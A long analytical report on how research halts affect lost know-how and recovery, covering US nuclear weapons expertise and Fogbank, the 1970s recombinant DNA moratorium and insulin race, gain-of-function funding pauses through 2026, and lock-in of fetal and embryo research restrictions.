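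The laboratories' work also changed. An article in Foreign Policy In Focus cites the anthropologist Joseph Masco's account of weapons scientists becoming "gerontologists" who study how warheads age. A defender of the laboratories' new facilities, quoted in the article, was sure that the scientists still knew how to design new weapons but not how to certify old ones. On this account, the laboratories were replacing one set of skills with another, so counting the retired designers would overstate the loss.

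Without a test, nobody can fully check this confidence. Senior designers could keep passing their judgement to younger ones after it had stopped being accurate, and both might feel equally sure of it.

The American halt in nuclear testing has not settled whether weapons know-how can be forgotten. The laboratories stayed open and kept hiring, so the halt did not meet MacKenzie and Spinardi's condition that no successors be trained. It has also lasted less than two generations. A designer who was 30 when testing ended would be 64 in 2026.

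Some critics doubt that the country needs so much design judgement. The physicists Ray Kidder and Richard Garwin, who was a long-standing consultant to the weapons programmes, both disputed the managers' case for stewardship. A government could instead keep rebuilding designs it has already tested. It would then depend less on designers but more on factories, and the best-documented American loss of know-how happened in a factory.

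### Fogbank

Fogbank is the code name of a material in some American warheads. Its composition and purpose are classified, but the history of its production is public. The Y-12 plant in Tennessee made it in the 1980s. In the early 1990s the government decided to end production and dismantle the facility, and only a small pilot plant survived. The government later chose to refurbish the W76, a submarine-launched warhead, and found it needed more Fogbank.

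GAO, the congressional audit office, reviewed the W76 work in *Nuclear Weapons* (2009). When that work began in 2000, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which runs the weapons plants, had few records of how workers had made the material. Almost all the staff who knew how to make it had retired or left, and the main production facility no longer existed.

NNSA recognised the danger and planned to open a new facility by March 2005, leaving two years to relearn the process before full production. Until then, staff would practise in the pilot plant, and the agency would consider a substitute material in case Fogbank proved too difficult to make.

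NNSA carried out each part of its plan badly. The new facility opened about a year late, partly because the contractor underestimated how long training staff and calibrating instruments would take, and partly because it disagreed with NNSA about safety rules. Y-12 had not built a new manufacturing facility for 30 years, so it was out of practice at construction too. Work in the pilot plant lapsed after NNSA moved the money to other weapons in 2003, and resumed in 2004. NNSA had dropped the substitute at the start because it was confident that it could make Fogbank again, having done so before. The Navy also preferred the original, which had been used in nuclear tests.

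In March 2007 NNSA discovered problems with the final batches. It launched an emergency effort called "Code Blue", which made Fogbank a priority for the laboratories and plants, but still missed its September 2007 date for the first refurbished warhead and completed it a year later. The Navy had to replace ageing parts in its old warheads while it waited.

GAO put the extra cost at $69 million: $22 million to fix Fogbank production, $23 million to develop a substitute after all, and $24 million to keep the warhead assembly plant on standby and maintain its technicians' skills. These sums are small for a programme whose estimated cost ranged from $2.1 billion to $6.2 billion, but they exclude what NNSA had already planned to spend on the new facility.

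NNSA denied that it had forgotten anything. In a Q&A reproduced by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation as *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), it blamed the closure of the old facility and said that retirements had only complicated the task. It had been producing Fogbank since spring 2008 and rated the new material at least as good as the old. Its dispute with GAO is partly about what counts as forgetting, because an agency can have a recipe on paper and still be unable to follow it, as MacKenzie and Spinardi would expect.

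Los Alamos acknowledged that knowledge had been lost in the title of its article about the recovery, "Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained". *Curating the Stockpile*, a comment on that article by the watchdog group Nuclear Watch New Mexico, attributed the trouble to an impurity, the kind of detail that written instructions can easily omit.

If the new facility opened around March 2006, relearning the process took about two years, the same time NNSA had originally allowed. The late opening therefore explains most of the warhead's delay. GAO noted that the facility's one-year delay almost exactly matched the programme's. The arms control analyst Jeffrey Lewis agreed that NNSA had managed production badly. In *Revisiting the W76-1 SLEP* (2009), he also blamed a later delivery delay on an unrelated part, which journalists had confused with Fogbank.

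Supporters of a new generation of warheads had cited Fogbank as a sign that the country could not keep refurbishing old ones forever, while Nuclear Watch New Mexico thought the recovery showed that existing programmes were sufficient. The outcome fits the second view better, but NNSA had help that a disarmed country might lack, including a pilot plant, working weapons laboratories and a Navy waiting for the product. Fogbank is therefore good evidence that a working weapons complex can replace one missing part, but weaker evidence that a country could rebuild the whole complex.

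Other refurbishments ran into related trouble. The W87 warhead, the first to go through the programme, was more than $300 million over budget and about two years late, in part because NNSA was restarting production plants that had atrophied. The B61 bomb needed a material that NNSA no longer made, and NNSA failed to produce a substitute. It solved the problem because the military relaxed a requirement and because retired bombs contained enough of the original material, a source that a country that had destroyed its old bombs would not have had.

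Weapons production facilities may take longer to replace than production know-how. In 2026, GAO reported that NNSA's major construction projects with approved budgets and schedules were $4.8 billion over budget and a combined 30 years late.

### What would make disarmament hard to reverse

Governments that want to abolish nuclear weapons need this kind of loss to last. Ritchie describes a spectrum of irreversibility, extending earlier work by the research group VERTIC. At one end, a state dismantles its weapons but keeps the components, the factories and the staff, so it could rearm quickly. Further along, it gives up every means of production. Reversal would be harder still if the state also gave up the nuclear reactors and fuel plants that support related skills. But the Non-Proliferation Treaty guarantees its members the right to peaceful nuclear energy, and many governments want reactors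 to replace fossil fuels.

Ritchie thinks a weapons complex could break down because maintaining one takes constant effort. Officials have to fund it, train recruits, modernise the plants and keep politicians interested. He acknowledges that this is partly speculation, since no long-established nuclear state has disarmed. South Africa, which gave up a small arsenal, is the closest example.

He thinks no process can guarantee that disarmament is permanent, because a state that made rearming a national priority, whatever the time and cost, would probably succeed. He therefore separates a state's capacity to rearm from its intention. Closing plants and dispersing staff reduces capacity, but intention depends on what people think the weapons are for, and it might change much faster than a government could train new designers.

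Whether weapons know-how can be forgotten matters for proposals that disarmed states could deter one another through their ability to rebuild. Foreign Policy In Focus' *Can the Genie of Nuclear Knowledge Ever Be Put Back in the Bottle?* quotes Christopher Ford's warning that weapons design can be "terribly hard to re-learn after a long absence". If he is right, this deterrence would weaken unevenly as designers retired, because a state that kept its designers busy on related work could rearm years before one that had let them go.

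## How recombinant DNA research recovered from its moratorium

Molecular biologists halted some of their own recombinant DNA experiments in 1974, when the field was only about three years old, so they had much less to forget than weapons designers do. Researchers make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different sources, often different species. They usually put it into bacteria, which copy it as they multiply (called cloning) and can sometimes make the protein it encodes.

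The field recovered so fast that it has become the standard example of a harmless moratorium. But the moratorium lasted only seven months, and most of the delay came from the safety rules that replaced it, which stayed strict for several years.

### Berg's postponed experiment

The first halt affected a single laboratory. In December 1970 Janet Mertz, a graduate student, joined Paul Berg's group at Stanford and began preparing to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that can cause cancer in animals, into the gut bacterium *E. coli*. She described the plan at a summer course in June 1971. Robert Pollack, who taught the course, feared that the bacteria might spread cancer genes among people and telephoned Berg to object.

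*Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) uses letters and interviews to reconstruct what followed. Berg at first saw no real danger, but that winter he suspended part of the work. His colleague David Jackson had already joined SV40 to bacterial DNA in a test tube in October, making the first DNA from two unrelated species. The laboratory kept joining DNA and held off only on putting the hybrids into living cells.

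Mertz studied SV40 by other means instead, and her work made the postponed experiment much easier for everyone else. In 1972 she and Ronald Davis found that the enzyme EcoRI leaves "sticky" ends where it cuts DNA, so any two pieces cut with it can join. By June she was making SV40 hybrids very efficiently. At a meeting that August, someone asked whether she had tried putting them in bacteria, and she answered that she had sterilised them instead.

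Other researchers soon used her method on DNA that seemed safer. In March 1973 Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) joined two pieces of bacterial DNA and cloned the result. By October they and John Morrow, another of Berg's students, had cloned frog DNA. Berg learned of the frog experiment only after it had worked, and was upset.

If Berg's group had gone ahead and its hybrids had worked in bacteria, it might have cloned recombinant DNA at any time after October 1971. His caution therefore delayed the field's first success by at most 17 months, or nine if the group had needed Mertz's better method. Berg's laboratory, however, never regained its lead.

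### Seven months of moratorium, years of rules

Boyer described the new method at a conference in June 1973, and the audience voted to ask the US National Academy of Sciences to look into the risks. At the academy's request, Berg formed a committee. In a letter published in *Science* on 26 July 1974, the committee asked researchers everywhere to defer two kinds of experiment. One was giving bacteria genes for toxins, or for resistance to antibiotics that they could not already resist. The other was linking genes from animal viruses to plasmids, the small rings of DNA that researchers use to carry genes into bacteria.

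The committee advised researchers not to clone other animal DNA "lightly", so anyone willing to take care could still do work like Morrow's. It had not asked for a halt to all recombinant DNA research, though some later accounts describe one.

*The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015), a case study of how scientists respond to risk, found that researchers universally observed the moratorium, although some disagreed with it and nobody enforced it. The committee had also called for an international meeting, which took place at Asilomar in California from 24 to 27 February 1975. The 150 or so participants agreed to resume most of the research under safety precautions. An advisory committee at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of the work, adopted their draft as interim rules on the day the meeting ended. Full guidelines followed on 23 June 1976.

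| Halt or rule | In force | What researchers could not do | What they could still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berg's own halt | From late 1971 | Put SV40 hybrids into living cells, in his laboratory | Join DNA in test tubes |
| Moratorium | July 1974 to February 1975 | Add new resistance or toxin genes to bacteria, or link animal virus genes to plasmids | Other recombinant DNA work, with caution over animal DNA |
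| Interim rules | February 1975 to June 1976 | A small class of the most dangerous experiments | Other experiments, with precautions |
| Strict NIH guidelines | June 1976 to late 1978 | The prohibited class, and anything without the required laboratory and plasmid | Experiments that met the safety level for their type |
| Cambridge moratorium | 1976 to early 1977 | Recombinant DNA research in the city | The same research elsewhere |

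The guidelines slowed research because they required safeguards that laboratories did not yet have. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, the guidelines assigned each type of experiment a physical and a biological safety level. The physical levels ran from P1, which was ordinary good practice, to P4, which required airlocks, protective clothing and a shower on the way out. P3 required a laboratory under negative air pressure. The lowest biological level, EK1, used a standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*. EK2 required strains so weakened that only about one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. EK3, the highest level, required feeding the bacteria to animals to check that they were safe.

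Researchers also had to wait for officials. The NIH had to certify each plasmid before anyone could use it, its advisory committee met only four times a year, and its recombinant DNA office described itself as "desperately understaffed". Cook-Deegan describes how the NIH froze the recombinant DNA grants of Charles Thomas, a Harvard scientist, for five months because it had no safety agreement on file for his experiments. Investigators eventually found that he had broken no safety rule and blamed the missing agreement on bureaucratic confusion.

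The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, imposed its own moratorium as residents argued over whether the guidelines made the research safe enough to do in their city. It also appointed a committee of citizens to investigate. The council lifted the moratorium in early 1977, and a review board made up mostly of non-scientists then oversaw the experiments. Several other local governments passed similar measures.

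By late 1978 the NIH was relaxing its rules for DNA from higher organisms. Biologists had discovered that animal genes contain interruptions, called introns, which bacteria cannot remove, so a natural animal gene was unlikely to work in *E. coli* by accident. The NIH relaxed the rules further after large numbers of hybrids proved harmless. By 1995 most such experiments were unregulated, and good high schools were teaching them.

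Tumour virus research, where the worry had begun, was delayed longest. Berg suspended his SV40 experiment in 1971, and his committee's letter extended the pause to all such work in 1974. The NIH did not set terms for cloning virus genes in bacteria until 1976, five years after Pollack's telephone call, and researchers then still had to find laboratories and plasmids that met them.

### The race to make human insulin

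The rules' effects are best documented in the race to make human insulin in bacteria. Diabetics at the time injected insulin from animals, which often caused allergic reactions, so a human version could bring medical benefits and large profits. Groups at UCSF, Harvard and a new company, Genentech, pursued it and each responded to the rules differently.

The UCSF group, under William Rutter and Howard Goodman, started with the rat gene. By January 1977, half a year after the guidelines appeared, the NIH had certified only two plasmids for work with mammalian DNA. Rutter later testified that his group had delayed its work while it waited for a better one. It preferred pBR322, which Boyer's laboratory, also at UCSF, had developed.

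In mid-January the NIH advisory committee provisionally approved the plasmid pBR322, and Axel Ullrich, a postdoctoral researcher from Germany, heard the news by telephone. He began cloning at once, apparently unaware that the NIH director still had to certify the plasmid. He and his colleagues learned of the mistake on 4 February but kept growing and analysing the clones they had. By 2 March Ullrich had confirmed that he had the insulin gene.

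On 19 March, after Rutter spoke informally to an NIH official, Ullrich destroyed the bacteria. The NIH certified another plasmid, pMB9, on 18 April. Three weeks later the group submitted a paper that described cloning the gene in pMB9, and on 23 May it announced that it had cloned a mammalian gene for the first time.

When the University of California sued the drug company Eli Lilly over its insulin patents, a federal judge did not accept the group's claim that it had repeated the work. In a 1995 ruling, which Cook-Deegan reprints in part, the judge found that the published data came from the original clones. Ullrich had kept their purified DNA, and Rutter and Goodman had recorded a decision to keep it in letters to each other that March. Gilbert, who led the Harvard group, testified as an expert that the published fragments began and ended at the same points as the old ones. A second experiment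 would have been unlikely to reproduce all of those points by chance.

The judge ruled that the university could not enforce the patent. The Federal Circuit reversed that part of the decision in *The Regents of the University of California v. Eli Lilly and Company* (1997), although it too thought the group appeared to have used pBR322. It instead held the disputed patent claims invalid because the university had described the rat DNA but not the human DNA it was also claiming.

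Obeying the rules would have delayed Ullrich's start by about three months if he had waited for pMB9, or almost six months if he had waited for pBR322, which the NIH certified on 7 July. Neither delay would have made the work safer. Tests in May showed that pBR322, in weakened bacteria, was among the safest combinations available, and Cook-Deegan describes pMB9 as technically inferior and less safe.

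Human insulin was harder to clone because the guidelines required a P4 laboratory for work with the natural human gene. Walter Gilbert's Harvard group had already made rat insulin in bacteria. In the DNA Learning Center interview *Government restrictions on working with recombinant DNA, Walter Gilbert*, he recalled flying to England with students, postdoctoral researchers and "a laboratory in a kit" to use a P4 laboratory at Porton Down, the British germ warfare establishment. They showered on the way in and out, changed all their clothes and had gas masks ready in case of an alarm. They worked there for a month but failed to clone the human gene.

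The moratorium had ended years before Gilbert's trip, although the centre's introduction to the interview gives it as the reason he went. He went abroad to comply with a safety rule, whereas researchers who relocate are usually trying to escape one. The move still put his group at a disadvantage, because it had only a month in a borrowed laboratory, while a group working at home could have tried again.

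Boyer, who had founded Genentech in April 1976 with Robert Swanson, a young venture capitalist, did not want to work in a P4 laboratory and avoided the requirement by using a synthetic gene. The NIH was strict about natural human DNA because unknown fragments, such as dormant viruses, might come along with the gene. A gene that chemists built from scratch would contain only the sequence they had chosen. In February 1977 Boyer arranged for Arthur Riggs and Keiichi Itakura, at the City of Hope Hospital in southern California, to build one for insulin.

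Insulin suited this method because it is a small protein. Its two chains have 21 and 30 amino acids, and biochemists already knew the order of the amino acids, so they could work out a DNA sequence to produce each chain. The team first tried the method on the hormone somatostatin and announced in December 1977 that it had worked. For insulin, the team produced the two chains in separate strains of *E. coli*, each attached to a bacterial protein. The review *Strategies to Enhance Periplasmic Recombinant Protein Production Yields in Escherichia coli* describes how the makers then cut the chains free, purified them and joined them into working insulin.

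Genentech announced on 6 September 1978 that it had made human insulin using recombinant DNA, according to *How to produce 'marketable and profitable results for the company'*, a history of the drug Roferon A. Eli Lilly signed a contract with Genentech, and in 1982 the insulin became the first protein made with recombinant DNA that American regulators approved as a drug.

Riggs later said that the controversy over recombinant DNA had changed the plan, so Genentech's choice is a clear case of diversion. Genentech also reached the goal first using the permitted method. The University of California had claimed human insulin DNA in its May 1977 patent application, but it did not file an application based on the actual human sequence until September 1979, a year after Genentech's announcement.

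The order might have been different without the rules, which required a P4 laboratory for cloning the human gene. Ullrich cloned the rat gene in less than seven weeks, and his group might otherwise have attempted the human one in 1977. If that attempt would have succeeded, the rules delayed human insulin by about a year, but if it would have failed, as Gilbert's did, they may not have delayed it at all. Either way, the delay was shorter than the four years Genentech and Lilly took to turn the result into an approved drug.

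### Why the field recovered

Researchers could resume the deferred experiments almost as soon as the moratorium ended, so the restoration time was close to zero. The lag for those experiments was at most seven months, not counting the delay the rules added, and there was probably no lag for the many experiments that had continued.

The committee had kept the moratorium narrow, partly so that other scientists would accept it. Researchers who had to put off one experiment could therefore usually do another with the same enzymes, plasmids and bacteria. Under the forgetting equation, at the rate estimated for Lockheed's aircraft workers, a team would keep 75% of its experience after seven months without any practice. If each month of permitted work counted for 70% of a month on the forbidden task, the team would keep about 93%. On a 20% learning curve, its costs at the restart would be 2–3% higher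 than before.

Even this probably overstates the loss, because the technique was easy to learn. Berg recalled that Mertz's discovery had made it simple enough for a high school class to do with commercially available materials. Unlike weapons design, the basic method of cloning depended mainly on published instructions and on enzymes that laboratories could buy or share. The same ease had helped cause the alarm, because it attracted biochemists who had never learned to handle germs, some of whom poured gallons of bacterial culture down the laboratory drain.

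Teams also had good reason to stay together. The committee had tied the moratorium to a conference only months away, and because the moratorium covered only certain experiments, funders had no cause to end anyone's grant. Cohen and Boyer signed the letter and remained in the field. Mertz left after her doctorate because of doubts about genetic engineering that she had held since before the moratorium. She moved to England to study tumour viruses by other methods and wanted nothing more to do with recombinant DNA.

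The field attracted money throughout this period. The National Cancer Act of 1971 had expanded research on viruses that might cause cancer, where Berg's project had started. In May 1974, two months before the moratorium, the *New York Times* reported that bacteria might one day make insulin, and the article prompted Stanford's licensing manager to seek a patent on Cohen and Boyer's method. The US patent office provisionally allowed most of the claims on 31 March 1975, about a month after Asilomar. By mid-1976 Genentech had $100,000 from investors, which it spent on the insulin project. A laboratory that resumed its deferred work in 1975 therefore entered a field with more money and better tools than before the pause. In the earlier formula, *s* was probably greater than *g*, so the field could make up its lag.

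The rules were also easy to change. Members of Congress introduced sixteen bills on recombinant DNA in the late 1970s, but none became law, so the NIH could relax its guidelines as evidence came in. By 2010 it had revised them nearly thirty times. Companies were free to ignore the guidelines but followed them anyway. Berg thought commercial prospects also helped end political interest in a ban.

Because all these conditions were present, this case cannot show which of them mattered most. A field with a simple technique and eager investors might have recovered from a badly designed moratorium too. The organisers deserve credit for a halt that was narrow, short and widely observed, but they were also lucky in its timing, because the technology was young and its uses were just becoming obvious. A field in decline would have had less to draw people back.

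### How much the pause cost

Berg thought that the field's eventual success might owe much to its early caution, and according to the National Library of Medicine's history, the moratorium slowed progress only briefly. But James Watson, the co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, described "a couple of year delay" in an interview that Grace quotes, during which he thought about regulations instead of science. He had signed the 1974 letter but soon came to oppose any regulation of the research, and at Asilomar he, Cohen and Joshua Lederberg voted against the organisers' statement.

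These accounts cover different periods, so they contradict each other less than they seem to. The moratorium was brief, as Berg's side says, but Watson was counting the time until he could do the experiments he wanted, which includes the wait for guidelines and for permission to work under them. His estimate is credible for someone who wanted to study tumour viruses, because that work fell into one of the most restricted categories. A researcher who cloned bacterial genes would have lost much less time.

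There is also disagreement about what the delay achieved. No dangerous organism emerged, and most scientists now think the research was fairly safe all along. Grace reports that they still dispute whether their predecessors should have known this in 1975. Laboratory safety habits did improve, which was useful for work with natural germs. But delay was also dangerous if it held up treatments. At an earlier meeting on laboratory hazards in 1973, Francis Black of Yale argued that controlling cancer sooner might justify even five or ten deaths among researchers.

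Berg's strongest argument is that scientists won public trust by raising the alarm themselves, and would have had much less of it if outsiders had done so. That trust may have helped to keep Congress from writing the rules into law. Cook-Deegan thinks that inflexible legislation would have been a serious error, and that Congress might have passed it if news of the UCSF violation had come out in the spring of 1977 instead of that September. However, the scientists' letter had also publicised the danger, and without it there might have been less demand for legislation. The fact that Congress didn't legislate therefore supports Berg only if the public would have become alarmed anyway. That seems likely, since the experiments were getting easier and newspapers were already covering them.

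Yi argues that the halts and the rules affected who received credit and who owned the patents. Stanford applied for its patent in November 1974, during the moratorium, and named only Cohen and Boyer as inventors. Morrow was the first author of the frog paper, and Robert Helling had worked on the earlier experiment with bacterial DNA. Both refused to sign away their claims, and Helling argued that Mertz and Davis should also be listed as inventors. None of them received legal recognition. Yi also argues that Genentech might not have won the insulin race without Asilomar.

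The evidence that the moratorium deprived individual scientists of credit is uneven. Cohen, Boyer and Morrow had finished their main experiments by October 1973, nine months before the moratorium, so it cannot have prevented Mertz or Berg from doing the first cloning. They missed that chance because Berg privately halted the work in 1971 and Mertz herself decided to stop. Stanford's lawyers left Morrow and Helling off the patent because of how they judged inventorship, and they might have done the same without any pause in research.

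The case is stronger for insulin, where the rules led Gilbert to work at Porton Down and gave Boyer a reason to use synthetic DNA. Even there, nobody can say who would have won without the rules. The trial judge suggested that UCSF might not have been first to apply for its rat insulin patent if it had followed them, but the Federal Circuit called this "unfounded speculation". The court was applying a strict standard of proof, however, and a delay of three to six months, though minor in the history of the field, could easily have affected which laboratory got the patent when several were competing.

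## How temporary halts become lasting ones

Lock-in occurs when a halt announced as temporary becomes a lasting restriction, and fear of it is a common objection to pausing frontier AI. The organisers of the recombinant DNA moratorium tied it to one international meeting, and the halt ended when the meeting did. Other moratoria have outlasted the reviews they depended on.

Lock-in can turn a short delay into a serious loss, because a longer halt usually means more missed progress and more lost skill.

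### How lock-in happens

A lasting halt often begins when a government sets a reasonable condition, such as stopping some research until experts have reviewed the risks, or allowing it only if a review board approves each project. If the board then loses its budget, or a minister refuses its advice, the rule stays in force but nobody is left to approve the research.

Restarting halted research takes a new decision by a politician or senior official, who has little to gain from it. Scientists get the credit if the research succeeds, and patients may not benefit for a decade, but the official gets the blame if it causes an accident or offends voters. Leaving the halt in place is safer for the official, because nobody can point to the treatments that would otherwise have existed. The researchers who most wanted to resume also find other work, so fewer people ask for the halt to end.

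A restriction can also last because a government used the pause to study the risks and then decided that the research should stop for good. That is a policy choice, whereas lock-in can happen without anyone deciding that the research is too dangerous.

### The bird flu pause

Gain-of-function research, which makes germs more contagious or more dangerous, is usually meant to help scientists prepare for natural outbreaks.

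In late 2011 an advisory board to the US government reviewed two unpublished papers on the transmission of H5N1 bird flu. The virus had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread between people. In January 2012 the lead scientists and 37 colleagues agreed to stop transmission research for 60 days. *Transmission studies resume for avian flu* (Fouchier, García-Sastre and colleagues, 2013) says they wanted time to explain the benefits of the research and its safety measures, and to let governments review their rules.

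The 60-day pause on modified H5N1 research lasted a year. In January 2013, 40 scientists declared it over because some countries had met its aims and others were close. The United States was still working on its rules, according to CIDRAP's *Research moratorium on modified H5N1 viruses ends* (2013), but the scientists did not wait because they could not tell how long that would take. Ron Fouchier's group in the Netherlands expected to resume its work within weeks, except for the part funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group at the University of Wisconsin had to wait for the American rules.

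The signatories could end the pause themselves, which protected it from becoming permanent. It also meant that the people who wanted to resume decided when the pause was complete. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University, called their decision to resume "premature and irresponsible" because nobody had independently compared the risks with the benefits. An editorial in *Nature* also said that such an assessment was still missing, but that the year had produced better explanations of the precautions and closer scrutiny of the claimed benefits.

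### The federal funding pause of 2014 to 2017

The American rules came out in February 2013 and set the pattern for later ones, as Epstein (2025) traces in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*. Officials checked certain bird flu projects against mandatory criteria, such as whether a safer method could answer the same question. A group above the funding agency then reviewed each project. The agency could not fund a project the group refused, and it could still decline one the group approved.

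In 2014 federal laboratories reported several safety lapses, including a shipment of live anthrax and forgotten vials of smallpox. None involved gain-of-function work, but they alarmed the government. On 17 October the White House paused federal funding for projects likely to make influenza or the coronaviruses SARS and MERS more harmful or contagious in mammals.

The pause had no end date and was to last until "a robust and broad deliberative process" had produced a new policy. Agency heads could exempt a project if it was urgently necessary for public health or national security, but as Epstein points out, the word "urgently" meant that even necessary research had to wait if it was not urgent. NIH stopped roughly twenty projects and later exempted about half of them.

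The review was slow, but the participants finished it. The National Academies held two symposia, a contractor delivered a risk-benefit analysis in April 2016, and the government's biosecurity advisory board made its recommendations that May. The White House issued guidance in January 2017. The pause ended in December 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which oversees NIH, adopted a review framework. It had lasted 38 months, half of them after the advisory board made its recommendations.

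Over the following years, HHS put only a handful of projects through the new review. Perhaps the review discouraged researchers from applying, or NIH referred too few projects, or few laboratories wanted to do this work. Nobody knows how many projects researchers decided not to propose, so it is hard to tell which explanation is right.

A team that did nothing for 38 months would keep about 21% of its experience if it forgot at the rate Benkard estimated for Lockheed's aircraft workers. On a 20% learning curve, its costs would be about 65% higher at the restart. But virologists could still study the same viruses in other ways. If that work counted for 70% as much as the forbidden work, they would keep about 76% of their experience and their costs would rise by only 9%.

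The greater danger was that people would leave. Tham and colleagues found that even short gaps in funding drove staff out of laboratories that relied on one grant. Nobody appears to have tracked the staff of the laboratories whose work NIH stopped in 2014, so claims that the pause emptied the field rest mostly on anecdotes. The documented effects are mainly delays to particular projects.

### The suspension that began in 2025

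In May 2024 the government announced a broader oversight policy, due to take effect a year later. On 5 May 2025, just before that policy took effect, President Donald Trump ordered a new pause on research that could make a germ or toxin more dangerous to Americans. Officials had 120 days to write a replacement policy, according to *Dangerous Gain of Function (dGOF)*, a University of Minnesota guide for its researchers.

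NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025) put the order into effect in June. According to a University of Maine summary, NIH would end its support for such research by foreign institutions in "countries of concern" or countries with inadequate oversight. It would suspend all other such projects at least until the new policy was in force.

The 120 days ran out in early September without a policy, so there were still no permanent restrictions, and suspended researchers had no way to apply to resume. The delay also frustrated opponents of gain-of-function research, including Bryce Nickels, a Rutgers geneticist who had reviewed drafts of the policy for NIH. They told Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, that they feared the government would never impose meaningful limits. There were signs that NIH was still funding risky work.

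The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), came in July 2026, almost eleven months late. It bars agencies from funding "dangerous" gain-of-function research at all. Research counts as dangerous if it involves any of seven outcomes, such as making a germ spread more easily or resist treatment, and could also seriously harm society. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director called this the first explicit prohibition.

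Earlier frameworks let officials approve risky work if its benefits were great enough. Under the new policy, a project that might be prohibited goes to a single independent review body, whose main task is to establish that it is not. The government justified the prohibition by saying that the possible benefits of some research clearly do not outweigh the risks. Supporters could therefore argue that the earlier pauses were too weak and that a lasting restriction is right.

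The borderline projects are a better example of lock-in, because officials have not decided that they are too dangerous. They remain suspended until agencies issue detailed guidance and set up the review body. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) set deadlines of 90 days for the body and 120 days for the guidance, both before the end of November, but another passage allows departments 180 days for guidance, until January 2027. By early December, NIH did not appear to have announced that the body existed or that the suspension was over.

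According to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (虎嗅网, 2026), a Chinese report, the suspension covers 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis. Scientists question whether the tuberculosis projects should be included, since the disease spreads slowly and is treatable. Earlier rules applied to limited lists of germs, but *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) explains that the new policy focuses on the possible consequences of the research. That makes it harder for a laboratory to know in advance whether the policy covers its work.

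SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* excerpts an article in which Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long wanted tighter controls, says officials could apply the policy in ways that "range from too permissive to too restrictive". Laboratories may lean towards the restrictive reading because a researcher who fails to recognise and report dangerous work can lose current federal funding and become ineligible for new life science funding for up to five years. Many may drop a borderline topic rather than take that risk.

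ASM, formerly the American Society for Microbiology, objected that the policy would weaken the country's response to future outbreaks. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, ASM's chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, argued for spending on safer facilities and training instead. Whether that would be enough depends on how bad the worst accident could be, which the scientists involved have disagreed about since 2012.

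Research can also return in a narrower form. SEJ's *NIH Revives Network To Study Emerging Diseases, But With New Restrictions* (2026) reports that in October 2026 NIH revived a network that studies emerging diseases but banned it from looking for new viruses in wildlife. Researchers said the ban conflicted with the network's mission. The network could regain its budget and staff and still lose its skill at finding viruses in the field.

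### The claim that the pause pushed work abroad

Some critics say the 2014 pause pushed risky virus research out of the United States, particularly to the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China. The claim is disputed, and people often confuse it with the separate question of how the Covid-19 pandemic began.

U.S. Right to Know's *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show* describes how NIH applied the pause, using mid-2016 emails that the advocacy group obtained. An NIH committee was then deciding whether proposed coronavirus experiments at Wuhan were too dangerous to fund. By the group's account, the members discussed their concerns but relied on assumptions, skipped deeper checks and let the work proceed.

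If this account is right, NIH enforced its own pause loosely, but that doesn't show that the pause moved research abroad. The pause applied to federal money, so a laboratory could not escape it just by spending an NIH grant in China, and the grant that paid for the Wuhan work had begun before the pause. Better evidence would be an American project that moved because of the pause, or a foreign group that took up work an American laboratory had to drop.

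### Fetal and embryo research

American restrictions on fetal and embryo research are a clearer case of lock-in, because several of the bodies that could have ended them disappeared.

The first moratorium in the series went well. In 1974, after protests over experiments on aborted fetuses, Congress barred most research on living fetuses before or after an abortion until a new national commission made recommendations, which were due in four months. Cook-Deegan quotes the commission's executive director, who recalled that opponents of the research expected a whitewash while many scientists expected needless bans. The commission instead set conditions under which most of the research could continue, and the government wrote most of its recommendations into federal regulations.

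The trouble came from a provision that let an Ethics Advisory Board approve exceptions to the regulations. The commission had intended it for cases that fixed rules would not suit. But the regulations also barred federal money for research on in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise eggs outside the body, unless the board had reviewed it. The board began work in 1977 and found some IVF research acceptable, but the secretary of the health department never accepted its recommendations.

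In 1980 the board's budget went to a new presidential commission on medical ethics, which wrote reports but did not review individual projects. The regulation still required the board's approval, so researchers could no longer get federal money for IVF, although Congress had never voted to ban it. Cook-Deegan calls this a ban, though people often called it a de facto moratorium.

In the late 1980s a health secretary, Otis Bowen, decided to create a new board, but he left office just before signing its charter.

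Congress repeated the pattern in 1985, when it restricted research on living fetuses outside the womb and created an ethics committee whose tasks included reviewing the rules on risk. The committee operated for only eight months and never got to these tasks. It lost its funding in 1989, and the moratorium continued without it.

In another case, the reviewers completed their review, but a politician rejected the result. Early experiments had suggested that transplants of fetal tissue might treat Parkinson's disease, and in 1988 NIH asked for permission to fund such research. An assistant health secretary, Robert Windom, halted the funding until a panel had answered ten questions. The NIH director's advisory committee accepted the panel's recommendations, but the health secretary refused to allow tissue from elective abortions. The funding ban lasted until Bill Clinton became president in 1993.

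Congress lifted its restrictions on fetal research the same year, at Clinton's urging, and NIH could consider IVF projects again after a 13-year block on federal funding. The change came because an election had brought in a president willing to make the decision, even though reviewers had not resolved the ethical dispute.

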